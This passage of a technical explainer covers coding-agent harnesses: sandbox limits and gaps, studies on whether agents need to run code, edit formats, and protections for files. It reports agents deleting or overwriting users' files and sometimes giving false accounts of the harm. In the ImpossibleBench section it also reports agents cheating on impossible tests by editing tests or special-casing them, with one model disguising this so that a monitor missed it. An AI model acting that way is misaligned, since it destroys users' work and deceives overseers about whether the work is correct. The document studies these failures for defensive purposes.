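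Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 percentage points, while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points. The drop in errors is too small to explain the gain, so the extra resources must have helped agents solve tasks they would otherwise have failed. In total, the agent with no limit scored 6 points higher than the one under strict limits.

One task required the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models began by installing the usual Python data-analysis libraries. Under a tight memory limit, the container ran out of memory during the installation, before the agent had written any of its solution. Other models implemented the mathematics using only what comes with Python, which needs far less memory. The limit therefore affected which approach could succeed, although nobody had intended this.

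The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 of its problems ten times each and found that providing five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. A comparison of single runs would probably miss a difference that small. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked.

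Anthropic found effects in the same direction across several of its own models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It advises readers to doubt leaderboard leads of less than 3 points unless both agents had documented, matching resources.

### What a tight sandbox blocks

Limits on files and the network can stop legitimate work. In a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, Zhong and colleagues cite sandboxes that blocked test suites, builds and access to the GPU, the processor that most machine-learning software needs. They argue that frequent offers to rerun blocked commands push users to turn the sandbox off entirely.

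Many of these failures happen when an agent is doing harmless work. Codex makes a project's `.git` folder read-only, so the agent needs permission to act outside the sandbox to save a commit, which writes to that folder. On macOS, the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may be unable to verify secure connections from inside Claude Code's sandbox, and Anthropic suggests running them outside it. These tools often hold credentials for a company's code or servers, so this exception removes the sandbox's limits from some of the most powerful programs an agent can run.

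If a tool only needs to write to one extra folder, Anthropic recommends making that folder writable instead of running the tool outside the sandbox. The JavaScript test runner `jest` can hang in the sandbox because of an incompatible helper program, but an option that turns off the helper is enough to fix this.

The host's own security can also interfere with a sandbox. Ubuntu 24.04, a widely used version of Linux, by default prevents bubblewrap from creating the isolated view it needs. Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend exempting only bubblewrap. If that doesn't work, OpenAI gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine, which weakens the host's security so that the sandbox can run.

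Despite these difficulties, a third of Cursor's requests on supported systems ran in a sandbox, Haugland reported in February 2026.

### Programs and tools outside the boundary

The second premise of the argument for bounding is that the limits cover every tool and every program a tool starts. The part about programs is largely true for sandboxed commands, whatever the model chooses to run, because the programs they start inherit their limits. But a sandboxed command can also send a request to a program already running outside the sandbox, which doesn't inherit those limits.

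Docker's `docker` command, for example, sends requests through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, to a background service that carries them out with its own permissions. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives access to the host. As with Hardy's compiler, the harm comes from a program with more authority than whoever is using it. On Linux, Claude Code needs a seccomp filter to block Unix sockets, but the filter is optional.

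Gemini CLI can run in one Docker container and start its sandbox in another. Google's instructions for this setup require users to share the host's Docker socket with the first container. That container then does little to protect the host from Gemini CLI.

A sandbox that covers only shell commands doesn't limit the agent's other tools. Anthropic tells users to run the whole harness in a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime whenever they turn off approval prompts, and says the command sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended runs. Even then, an MCP server on another company's machine would act outside the sandbox, with whatever permissions that company had given it.

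Users can also exclude commands from the sandbox. An organisation can require Claude Code's sandbox, prevent the program from starting without it and block commands from being rerun outside it. But it can't lock the list of excluded commands, because Anthropic lets developers add their own entries. An administrator who relies on every command running in the sandbox therefore has to find out what each developer has excluded.

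## What running code adds to an agent's ability

Permission to run code expands what an agent can do more than any other permission. A program the agent starts can edit files, contact other machines and install libraries, as far as the sandbox allows. An operator who withheld this permission would have much less to contain, but withholding it is practical only if the agent still works well without it.

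A coding agent runs code to reproduce a bug, find the fault and check the fix. The agent that repaired the London branch's dates ran `pytest` before and after its edit. Without running the code, the agent would have had to work out what it does by reading it.

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. A proposed fix calls `format()`, which looks like Python's built-in function, but the project defines its own function with that name and the fix crashes. A model will miss the crash if it treats `format()` as the built-in function, but it can find the crash without running anything by tracing the name to its definition.

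### How often agents run tests

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first measured how often agents run code when nothing restricts them. They analysed 7,745 public traces (full logs of attempts at SWE-bench issues) from four harnesses and twelve models. Agents ran tests in every combination of harness and model, 8.8 times per issue on average. GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent averaged 2.0 test runs per issue, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands averaged 18.7.

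Test runs passed more often late in an attempt than early on. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, the share that passed rose from 42% in the first third of the conversation to 72% in the last. This doesn't show that running the tests helped, because a fix will pass more tests as it improves, whatever the reason. Measuring the benefit requires comparing the agent's results with and without the ability to run code.

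### Repairs without running the project

For their experiment, Lin and colleagues used the first 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified and the first 100 from SWE-bench Lite, a variant with 300. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model. Each agent attempted every issue at five levels of access, for 3,000 attempts in all:

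- no execution, with a prompt forbidding tests and project scripts, and the project's dependencies missing
- a budget of one test run
- a budget of three test runs
- unlimited execution, with a reminder that each run has a cost
- unlimited execution with no reminder

Commands for reading and searching files, such as `cat` and `grep`, stayed available at every level. The table compares the two extremes. Tokens here are the short pieces of text that providers count to measure a model's input and output, not credentials.

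| Agent | Issues | Resolved without execution | Resolved with unlimited execution | Tokens saved without execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63% | 64% | 56% |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64% | 67% | 62% |
| Codex | Lite | 74% | 73% | 14% |
| Codex | Verified | 73% | 75% | 1% |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7% | 6% | 26% |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13% | 14% | 68% |

Unlimited execution raised the resolve rate of the two commercial agents by an average of 1.25 percentage points. Any of the six differences could easily be due to chance. The outcome was the same with and without execution in 547 of the 600 pairs of attempts. In 29 pairs the agent succeeded only with execution, and in 24 it succeeded only without it. Claude Code finished in about half the time when it could not run tests, but Codex's time barely changed.

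The ban on running code was at first only an instruction, and Claude Code sometimes ignored it. It launched about 0.8 test commands per issue, and roughly half returned a usable result despite the missing dependencies. Lin and colleagues therefore reran the Verified issues with a harness rule that blocked code execution. Claude Code resolved 63% of the issues under the rule, 4 percentage points below its rate with unlimited execution.

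The budgets were also instructions, and they were even less effective. With a budget of one test run, Claude Code launched more than six per issue. The middle levels therefore provide little evidence about the value of a single test.

OpenCode did best with a budget of one, resolving 14% of the Lite issues and 17% of the Verified ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that, without a budget, test output filled its model's context window. Their own counts make this doubtful, because on Lite, OpenCode launched more test commands per issue under the budget (12.9) than with no limit (10.7).

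### Tokens per resolved issue

A fair comparison divides the tokens per attempt by the resolve rate, because an attempt that uses fewer tokens is worth less if it fails more often. Banning execution cut Claude Code's token use on SWE-bench Lite by 56%, so an attempt that uses 100 units of tokens with unlimited execution would use 44 without it.

- **With execution:** 100 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 156 units per resolved issue
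- **Without execution:** 44 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 70 units per resolved issue

Over 100 issues, running code uses another 5,600 units and produces one more fix. That is too little benefit for routine bugs, but it could be worthwhile if the extra fix brings an order service back online.

The saving from banning execution depends heavily on the agent. For Codex on the Verified issues, the same calculation gives about 136 units per fix without execution and 133 with it, so the ban slightly raised the figure. Codex already used so many tokens for other work that test output added little.

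The calculation omits the cost of maintaining an environment in which each project's tests can run, and including it would strengthen the case for the ban. It also omits the cost of finding out which fixes work. Without execution, 37 of every 100 attempts Claude Code returned on Lite failed, and somebody would have to test all of them to find the failures.

### Fixes that pass the agent's own tests

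Running tests helps only if the tests can expose the fault. Lin and colleagues looked at issues that an agent failed to resolve both with and without execution. Where the agent had run tests after editing, its own tests passed at least once in 81% of these failures for Claude Code and 100% for Codex. These percentages are approximate because the paper's tables give different counts of such issues, 58 or 84 for Claude Code and 48 or 55 for Codex.

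Ark's patch for rejecting incomplete orders failed in the same way. An agent that misunderstands an issue is likely to write a test based on the same misunderstanding.

Execution did little to help the commercial agents find the right file either. On the issues they failed both with and without execution, they edited a correct file 84 to 91% of the time, and execution changed each agent's rate by less than 2 points. On the issues they solved both ways, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time with or without execution, but this is less informative because a successful fix almost has to be in the right place.

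Writing more tests does not reliably produce more fixes. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified in which agents had only a shell. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of issues and resolved 71.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them for 83.6% and resolved 74.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and resolved 63.4%.

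Because comparisons between models could reflect differences in general ability, Chen and colleagues also changed the prompt for four models to encourage or discourage writing new test files. The number of resolved issues changed by at most 13 out of 500 for any model, a difference that chance could explain. All these agents could still run the project's existing tests, so the study measures the value of writing new tests, not the value of running code.

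Better reasoning may make test runs more useful. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes DeskCheck, a system that makes a model reason through the code at four stages of a repair. On SWE-bench Pro, a variant of SWE-bench, MiniMax-M3 resolved 53% of tasks without this reasoning and 68% with all four stages. The model could run tests in every configuration. The largest gain, from 61% to 68%, came from requiring the model to work out inputs and expected outputs before it wrote tests.

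A system can also judge a fix without running it, for instance by asking a second model. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that this avoids setting up an environment for each project, but that such judgements can be less reliable and may depend on the code's style instead of its behaviour.

### Purpose-built tools and the plain shell

Earlier research on tools instead examined how an agent should run commands and edit files. SWE-agent, an early harness, gave models purpose-built tools for working with code. Its developers reported in 2024 that these tools raised the resolve rate by 10.7 percentage points over a plain shell. Since then, mini-SWE-agent has scored well on SWE-bench Verified with only a shell.

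Better models probably explain much of this change. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent loop fixed and tested four models with either a shell alone or a set of dedicated tools. The tools helped models that were weak at using a shell. Models that were good at it worked effectively with the shell alone and cost substantially less to run that way, especially on command-line tasks.

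Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, compared three sets of tools:

- the agent's full default set
- a shell with tools for reading and searching files, but none for editing
- a single tool that runs Python and shell code and keeps its state between calls

The test used 100 SWE-bench issues and 93 computation tasks, such as data processing and numerical work. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each attempted every task three times with each set of tools. The table compares the single code tool with the cheaper of the other two sets.

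| Tasks | Agent | Difference in pass rate | Difference in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7%, within chance |
| Bug fixes | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4%, within chance |
| Bug fixes | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

Pass rates stayed within 3 points of each other, but on bug fixes, cost fell for Codex and rose for Claude Code. Codex combined several lookups in one script and limited how much text each script returned, so it used fewer tokens. Claude Code had to write a script for every file change, and its output grew by 40%. Most of its extra cost came from issues it failed to solve with at least one set of tools.

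All three sets could run code, so the comparison does not measure what execution adds.

Harnesses differ in more than their tools, but the choice of harness also has little consistent effect on success. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They divided SWE-bench Verified into 45 hard tasks, which annotators had estimated would take an hour or more, and 447 others. They also reran unchanged setups to measure how much results vary by chance.

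No harness consistently did best. On the hard tasks, average differences between harnesses were at most 1.5 points, well within what chance could produce. Switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning with the same harness, while switching the model changed 26%. With Claude Opus 5.5, the shell-only mini-SWE-agent solved 37 of the 45 tasks, Claude Code solved 36 or 37 depending on the run, and OpenCode solved 38.

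OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points on the 447 tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Liu and Han link the first result to OpenCode's failure to resume a response that had reached its length limit. However, raising the limit recovered only some of the lost tasks, and that gain could be due to chance.

The cost difference between harnesses also depended on the model. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every request, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. A harness with shorter instructions can still use more tokens overall if the model takes more steps, as happened when mini-SWE-agent was used with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

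### How far the repair results extend

Lin and colleagues' result is striking for ordinary bug fixes, but several features of the experiment could have hidden a benefit from execution. The result therefore doesn't establish that agents don't need to run code.

SWE-bench issues and their fixes are public, so the models may have learned some of the fixes in training and had less need to test them. Lin and colleagues compared the patches each agent wrote with and without execution. The two patches were identical in 24% of cases for Claude Code, 14% for OpenCode and 1% for Codex. These rates make word-for-word recall unlikely as the main explanation, but a model could remember where a fault lies and still write the repair differently each time.

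Lin and colleagues also point out that the training data for OpenCode's model ended before the release of SWE-bench Verified. That is weak evidence that the model hadn't seen the problems, because Verified's problems were selected from SWE-bench, which was published in 2023. OpenCode also resolved so few issues that a benefit from execution would have been hard to detect.

Each comparison used only 100 issues, so a resolve rate of 63% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 53% to 72%. A formal test showed that the two conditions were within 5 points of each other only for Codex on the Verified issues. The other five comparisons neither found a difference nor ruled out one of 5 points or more. On the Verified issues, all three agents did slightly better with execution.

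Most of the bugs were also simple. Yang and colleagues cite an audit that found 85.8% of SWE-bench Verified fixes change a single file. Lin and colleagues concluded that execution did not help more with complicated fixes. On the 13 Verified issues with the most scattered fixes, Claude Code resolved six without execution and three with it, but that sample is too small to settle the question.

Finally, the ban on execution was incomplete. The agents still ran some tests, and they kept a basic Python interpreter in which they could try out a line or two of code.

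Liu and Han answered some of these objections with a small experiment. They removed the shell from Claude Code and ran it with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on the 45 hard tasks. The agent had no network access, because models had looked up the published fixes in earlier runs. It solved 34 tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in three ordinary runs.

Without the shell, the model seems to have made up for some of the missing test runs with more reasoning. Its median reasoning per task was about 10,000 tokens, compared with 5,000 to 6,000 with the shell. The average cost was $1.86 per task, slightly above the $1.51 to $1.83 of the ordinary runs, so removing the shell did not produce the large savings Lin and colleagues found for Claude Code.

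This test used a stronger model, harder bugs and an enforced restriction, but only one run. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison of two harnesses on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. The model could also have learned these fixes in training. Still, both experiments suggest that strong agents can repair many well-described Python bugs without running the project.

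### Work that depends on running code

A bug fix is text, so a model can in principle write one without running anything. Other tasks produce a result only when a program runs. Lin and colleagues name performance tuning and some security analysis as possible exceptions to their findings, but neither they nor Liu and Han tested agents on such tasks with execution removed. The case for execution in these tasks therefore rests on what the tasks require rather than on results from either study.

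- **Performance work** needs measurements. How long a program takes depends on the processor, the installed libraries and the data, and the source code records none of these fully. A model can spot an obviously slow method by reading, but it has to time the program to know whether a change made it faster.
- **Data analysis** often asks for a number that nobody has yet calculated. Liu and Han used 150 questions from DABstep, a benchmark built on financial data files, and agents with execution answered 71 to 76% correctly. Without execution, an agent would have to read the rows into the conversation and do the arithmetic in text. It could write the right script and still be unable to give the answer.
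- **Terminal tasks** often require a change to the machine itself, such as a running server. An agent that can only edit files could write the server's configuration but could not start it.

Even an ordinary bug fix can depend on a fact that is not in the project, for example that the London branch's orders contain a second date format.

Preventing an agent from running its code also does not stop others from running it. In both experiments, the benchmark's graders ran every fix to see whether it worked, and a company would have to do the same before using one. If the agent cannot run its code in a sandbox, the code may first run on a machine that holds real credentials, as with the publishing script.

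SWE-bench's graders avoid this by waiting until the agent has finished, then applying each fix in a clean container and running the tests. A company could do the same with an agent that only reads and edits files. The agent couldn't revise its work after a failed test, but the reviewer would still see the test results before running the fix anywhere else.

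## Editing files, and what write access puts at risk

Even an agent that cannot run code can ruin a project by editing its files. The harm depends on how accurate its edits are and which files it can write to.

### One edit in four formats

A model has to describe each edit as text for the harness to apply. Suppose `dates.py` has one function for invoices and another for orders, and the agent has already added the line that loads the new date library:

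```python
from datetime import datetime
from dateutil import parser

def invoice_date(text):
    return datetime.strptime(text, "%m/%d/%Y")

def order_date(text):
    return datetime.strptime(text, "%m/%d/%Y")
```

The invoices come from an American supplier that writes the month first, so only the last line should change.

In a whole-file rewrite, the model outputs all eight lines with the last one changed, and the harness replaces the file. The change can't land in the wrong place, but the model has to reproduce everything it wants to keep. In a long file, it may drop a function or replace code with a placeholder such as "rest of the code unchanged". The harness saves whatever it receives, so the missing code is lost.

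In search and replace, the model supplies the old text and the new:

```
SEARCH
    return datetime.strptime(text, "%m/%d/%Y")
REPLACE
    return parser.parse(text, dayfirst=True)
```

This edit is ambiguous because the old text occurs twice. A harness that changes the first match would break the invoices and leave the orders as they were. Claude Code's edit tool would reject the edit because it requires exactly one match. The model could try again with the line `def order_date(text):` in both the old and new text. The edit also fails if the model gets even one space of the old text wrong.

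A unified diff, the format in which git displays changes, adds line numbers:

```
@@ -7,2 +7,2 @@
 def order_date(text):
-    return datetime.strptime(text, "%m/%d/%Y")
+    return parser.parse(text, dayfirst=True)
```

The header means that the change starts at line 7 and that the affected section is two lines long both before and after the edit. A minus sign removes a line, a plus sign adds one, and an unmarked line is context. If the model writes 4 instead of 7, a tool that relies only on the line number will change the invoice function. A tool that also checks the context will detect that line 4 doesn't match.

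A structured patch uses a landmark in the code instead of a number. OpenAI trained its GPT-4.1 model to write one such format, V4A:

```
*** Update File: dates.py
@@ def order_date(text):
-    return datetime.strptime(text, "%m/%d/%Y")
+    return parser.parse(text, dayfirst=True)
```

This fails if the landmark is missing or occurs more than once, for instance when two classes each contain a function with the same name. Models can also confuse formats. In *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 wrote a V4A patch more than half the time when it was asked for a unified diff without a description of the format.

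### When the old text almost matches

Models often reproduce code from memory with slightly different spacing, so some harnesses accept an approximate match. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent whose edit tool tries up to nine comparisons and stops at the first that succeeds.

The tool looks for an exact match for the search text, then for one that differs only in spaces at the ends of lines. Next it looks for a block whose first and last lines match, and compares the lines between them loosely. Later comparisons collapse runs of spaces, ignore indentation, or interpret codes such as `\n`, which stands for a new line. The last few trim the search text, try the first and last lines again with a stricter test of the middle, and look for trimmed matches throughout the file. When a comparison succeeds, the tool replaces the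 matching text in the file, even if it differs from the model's version.

OpenDev began with only two comparisons, and Bui says this was its largest source of "content not found" errors. Bui reports that the longer chain resolved the vast majority of failed edits but gives no figures.

Looser matching also makes the tool more likely to change the wrong code. When several blocks have the right first and last lines, OpenDev can accept one whose middle has a similarity score of only 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring indentation is risky in Python, where indentation determines which lines belong to a loop or a condition.

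OpenDev has several safeguards against editing mistakes. It rejects an edit that matches in more than one place. It also rejects any edit to a file that has changed since the agent last read it, which protects the work of a programmer editing the same file. After an edit, it gets a list of errors from a language server, a program that checks code as a person types, and passes up to 20 of them to the model. Its tool for writing whole files will not overwrite an existing file.

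### Reliability and token cost

*Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, April 2026) compared edit formats on 97 edits. A program derived each edit from the correct answer, wrote it in each format, applied it and checked the result. The table gives each format's average length in tokens.

| Edits | Whole-file rewrite | Search and replace | Unified diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 edits to prose documents | 695 | 45 | 67 |
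| 33 Python bug fixes | 54 | 38 | 55 |
| 33 JavaScript bug fixes | 104 | 61 | 83 |
| Failures in all 97 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

All 11 failures were ambiguous matches, in which the program changed the first occurrence of the text when the edit was meant for another. Rewriting a prose document took about 15 times as many tokens as search and replace. But for the short Python functions, a rewrite was no longer than a diff, which also needs a header and some surrounding lines.

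No model wrote these edits, so they could not contain a miscopied search text, a wrong line number or an omitted function. The comparison isolates a weakness that search and replace has even when the search text is copied perfectly.

Models usually did better with search and replace than with unified diffs. Glukhov and colleagues took 1,000 edits from public projects, gave models the old and new code, and asked them to express the difference in a given format. Claude 4 Sonnet's edits produced exactly the right code 94% of the time with search and replace and 82% with unified diffs. GPT-4.1 scored 95% and 81%. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano did better with unified diffs, scoring 50%, compared with 7% for search and replace.

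Wrong line numbers probably explain little of this gap, because the test ignored them whenever the surrounding text was enough to place a change, as it was for more than 99% of the edits. This suggests that a little context usually removes the ambiguity Liu found. Glukhov and colleagues think search and replace has an advantage because each replacement doesn't depend on the others, whereas a mistake in one part of a diff can invalidate the rest.

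Line numbers cause failures when a tool depends on them. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, on several edit formats. Their patching tool used only line numbers to place numbered diffs. On average across five benchmarks, the model solved 33% of tasks with standard unified diffs, and 38% when the code it received also displayed line numbers. It solved 54% with diffs located by the surrounding text and 57% with full rewrites.

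Replacing whole functions scored 57%, the same as rewriting everything. Cheng and colleagues also trained models to choose the shorter of a diff and a full rewrite. Combined with diffs that follow the structure of the code, this matched the accuracy of full rewrites and cut cost and delay by over 30% on long code.

Newer or larger models may make fewer of these mistakes, but the harness still determines what happens when one occurs. If the harness rejects an ambiguous edit, the agent uses a few more tokens to try again. If it changes the wrong function or saves an incomplete rewrite, nobody may notice until a test fails or a customer complains.

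### What 290 reports of file misuse contain

Write access allows much worse mistakes than a misplaced edit, because one shell command can delete every file the agent can write to. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports and presented the study at SOSP 2026, an operating-systems conference. Their criticism of sandboxes also draws on this study. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. Of these reports, 205 are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

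They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits in which somebody demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They worked through 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels. The table covers the 207 incidents and exploits, but for each point it leaves out reports with no information on that point.

| Aspect | Share of reports |
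|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Overwriting 44%, deletion 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Place | Inside the project 58%, outside it 42% |
| Agent's response | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, acknowledged the harm 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When the user noticed | At once 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Recovery | Easy 31%, with substantial effort 29%, partial loss 17%, total loss 23% |

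Two-fifths of the losses were at least partly permanent. Harm outside the project was split fairly evenly among system files, the user's own files and secrets. In one case, an agent trying to fix a missing file removed all the programs the user needed to build software.

Small errors have led agents to delete much more than they should have. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but a shell normally interprets that character as the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead. Another was supposed to delete only the files it had created but deleted all of the project's code.

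Zhong and colleagues found that the model contributed to the problem in 168 of the 290 reports, the harness in 218, and the user's review in 105. Many reports had more than one cause.

- **Model:** In 130 reports, the model output an action that did not match what the user wanted. In 56, it did not follow an instruction. In 28 of those, the instruction had dropped out of a long conversation when the harness condensed it, so even a model that obeyed every instruction it received would have failed.
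- **Harness:** Existing limits failed in 147 reports, and 130 involved fixed rules that were too loose or too strict for the task. In 77, the rules for the harness's file tools did not apply to its shell, so a shell command could make a change that the file tool would have refused.
- **User:** In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make the effect clear.

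None of these figures is a rate. Nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble, so the study cannot establish how likely an agent is to delete a file, or whether Claude Code, with 97 reports, is more dangerous than Codex, with 61. A popular product with a public issue tracker tends to collect more complaints.

The shares are probably skewed too. The study probably overstates how often losses are permanent, because people have more reason to report work they could not recover. It probably also overstates how often users notice losses at once, because they cannot report damage they never noticed. Complaints on a harness's own issue tracker are also likely to emphasise faults in the harness.

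The reports are more useful as evidence of what can go wrong. A team could use them to check its own setup, for example by testing whether the agent's shell can delete a file that its edit tool cannot.

### Staging, snapshots and undo

Git can restore a deleted file only to a version that somebody has committed. Developers often set git to ignore files that contain credentials or large amounts of data, and git does not track anything outside the project. Git also keeps its history in a folder inside the project, and an agent may be able to delete that folder. OpenDev records the changes its file tools make so that the user can undo them, but a shell command can change a file without using those tools.

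To cover every program the agent starts, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent's commands and the real disk. Its main mechanism is staging. When a command changes a file, YoloFS copies the file and changes the copy. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent but leaves it on the disk. The agent's programs work with the changed project as if the changes were real. At the end of the session, the user, not the agent, decides whether to commit the changes to the disk or discard them.

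YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the model a summary of the files the command created, changed or deleted. The model can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can see what happened and the model can restore them if going back was a mistake.

Undoing a command does not help if it has already read a private key. For such cases YoloFS uses progressive permission, which lets the user decide about a file when a program first tries to open it. Each file or folder has one of five rules:

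- allow all access
- allow reading and ask before writing
- allow reading and refuse writing
- ask before any access
- refuse all access

When YoloFS needs to ask whether to allow access, it pauses the program and shows the path and the operation. It refuses access if nobody answers in time. If a library that `pytest` loads tried to read the programmer's private key, the programmer would see the key's path in the question, even though the command looked harmless. After the answer, the program can continue without the restart that bubblewrap or Landlock would require.

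The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. For instance, a code formatter also deleted documentation, and a program meant to check code for errors deleted source files. Some of the destructive code was visible in a short script, but in three tasks it was inside a compiled program whose source the agent did not have.

Claude Code without YoloFS allowed the damage in ten of the 11 tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program and asked the user before running it. Codex asked in all 11 because its sandbox blocked the command, but it named only the command and not the hidden effect, so the user might well have approved it.

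With YoloFS, the same model in Claude Code noticed the damage in eight tasks and restored the earlier snapshot, without any prompt to look for destructive changes. In the other three, it accepted the changes as a normal part of the task. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and an installer replaced the project's settings with default values. These changes were still staged, so the user could reject them.

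This is encouraging, but the projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the summaries were short. A real build can change far more. In a separate speed test based on the Linux kernel, YoloFS had to commit more than 100,000 files, too many for anyone to review one by one.

The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. They told the agents to use shell commands. A program approved every request for permission and, where possible, chose the option to prevent repeat prompts.

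| Setup | Tasks completed | User decisions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of questions in Claude Code, but Codex asked just as few with an ordinary sandbox. YoloFS's advantage over Codex is that its questions name the file and the user can undo the changes. The experiment did not test whether people answer those questions better.

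YoloFS can undo only file changes. If a program sends data over the network while its file changes are staged, discarding those changes won't undo the transfer.

### Tests the agent can rewrite

Write access creates a different hazard when it includes the tests used to check the agent's work. If the agent alters a failing test, every test may pass while the bug remains. Even if no work is lost, the programmer then has false evidence that the bug is fixed.

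*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), from a different team than YoloFS, measured how often agents do this when they have no legitimate way to pass the tests. It took issues from SWE-bench Verified and altered the tests to contradict the issue descriptions. For the London branch's dates, the description might say that 03/04/2026 means 3 April while the test expects 4 March.

The benchmark has two versions of 349 such tasks. In the "one-off" version, one test has the wrong expected result, and in the "conflicting" version, an added test contradicts an existing one. The prompt told agents to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests. Any agent that passed must have violated the description or changed the tests, which the researchers count as cheating.

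GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Besides editing the tests, agents wrote code that recognised a particular test, gave different answers to repeated calls, or made unequal values count as equal. Editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting tasks, but GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods regularly.

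The researchers then varied what the agents could do with the test files. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but it also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from passing by editing the tests. This helped a lot with Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated that way. Read-only access did not stop agents from writing code that gave special answers to particular tests.

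Stricter prompts also reduced cheating, but much more on one benchmark than on the other. On LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, the strictest wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt cut it only from 66% to 54%.

Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a person worked better there. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Allowing several attempts with feedback from the tests raised average success across models on the solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised average cheating from 33% to 38%.

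All eight models in the experiment date from 2025, so these rates are not reliable estimates for the agents people use now. They also apply only to tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. The rate in ordinary work is presumably much lower, but it isn't zero. The researchers used another model to flag suspicious runs on the solvable tasks, and most of the flagged runs they checked by hand involved cheating. Three of the 290 reports in the file study also describe agents that changed tests instead of fixing the code.

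This cheating is hard to detect afterwards. On the SWE-bench tasks, monitoring models caught only 42 to 65% of it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 kept an outdated setting to match a faulty test and described this as backward compatibility. The monitor accepted the explanation.

### Read-only tests and protected paths

A protected path is a file or folder that the agent cannot change even though it can write to the surrounding workspace. Tests and the configuration that determines which tests run are obvious candidates. Other files may need protection too. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected include cases of agents overwriting credential files or changing the code editor's security settings.

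Harnesses differ in how their built-in file tools handle writes. The table is based on the same researchers' 2026 comparison, and these defaults may have changed since.

| Harness | Writing inside the project | Writing outside it | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | For each path or tool |
| Codex | Allows | Refuses | None |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | For each path or tool |
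| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | For each tool |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | A blocklist, applied on a best-effort basis |
| Copilot in VS Code | Asks | Refuses | None |

A rule in a file tool is easy to set up, but it doesn't apply to shell commands. OpenDev lets users add hooks that inspect any tool call and can block it before it runs, and Bui suggests using them to protect paths. But a hook that checks only the path in an edit request would also miss changes made through the shell, and one that checks shell commands has to work out from their text which files they will change.

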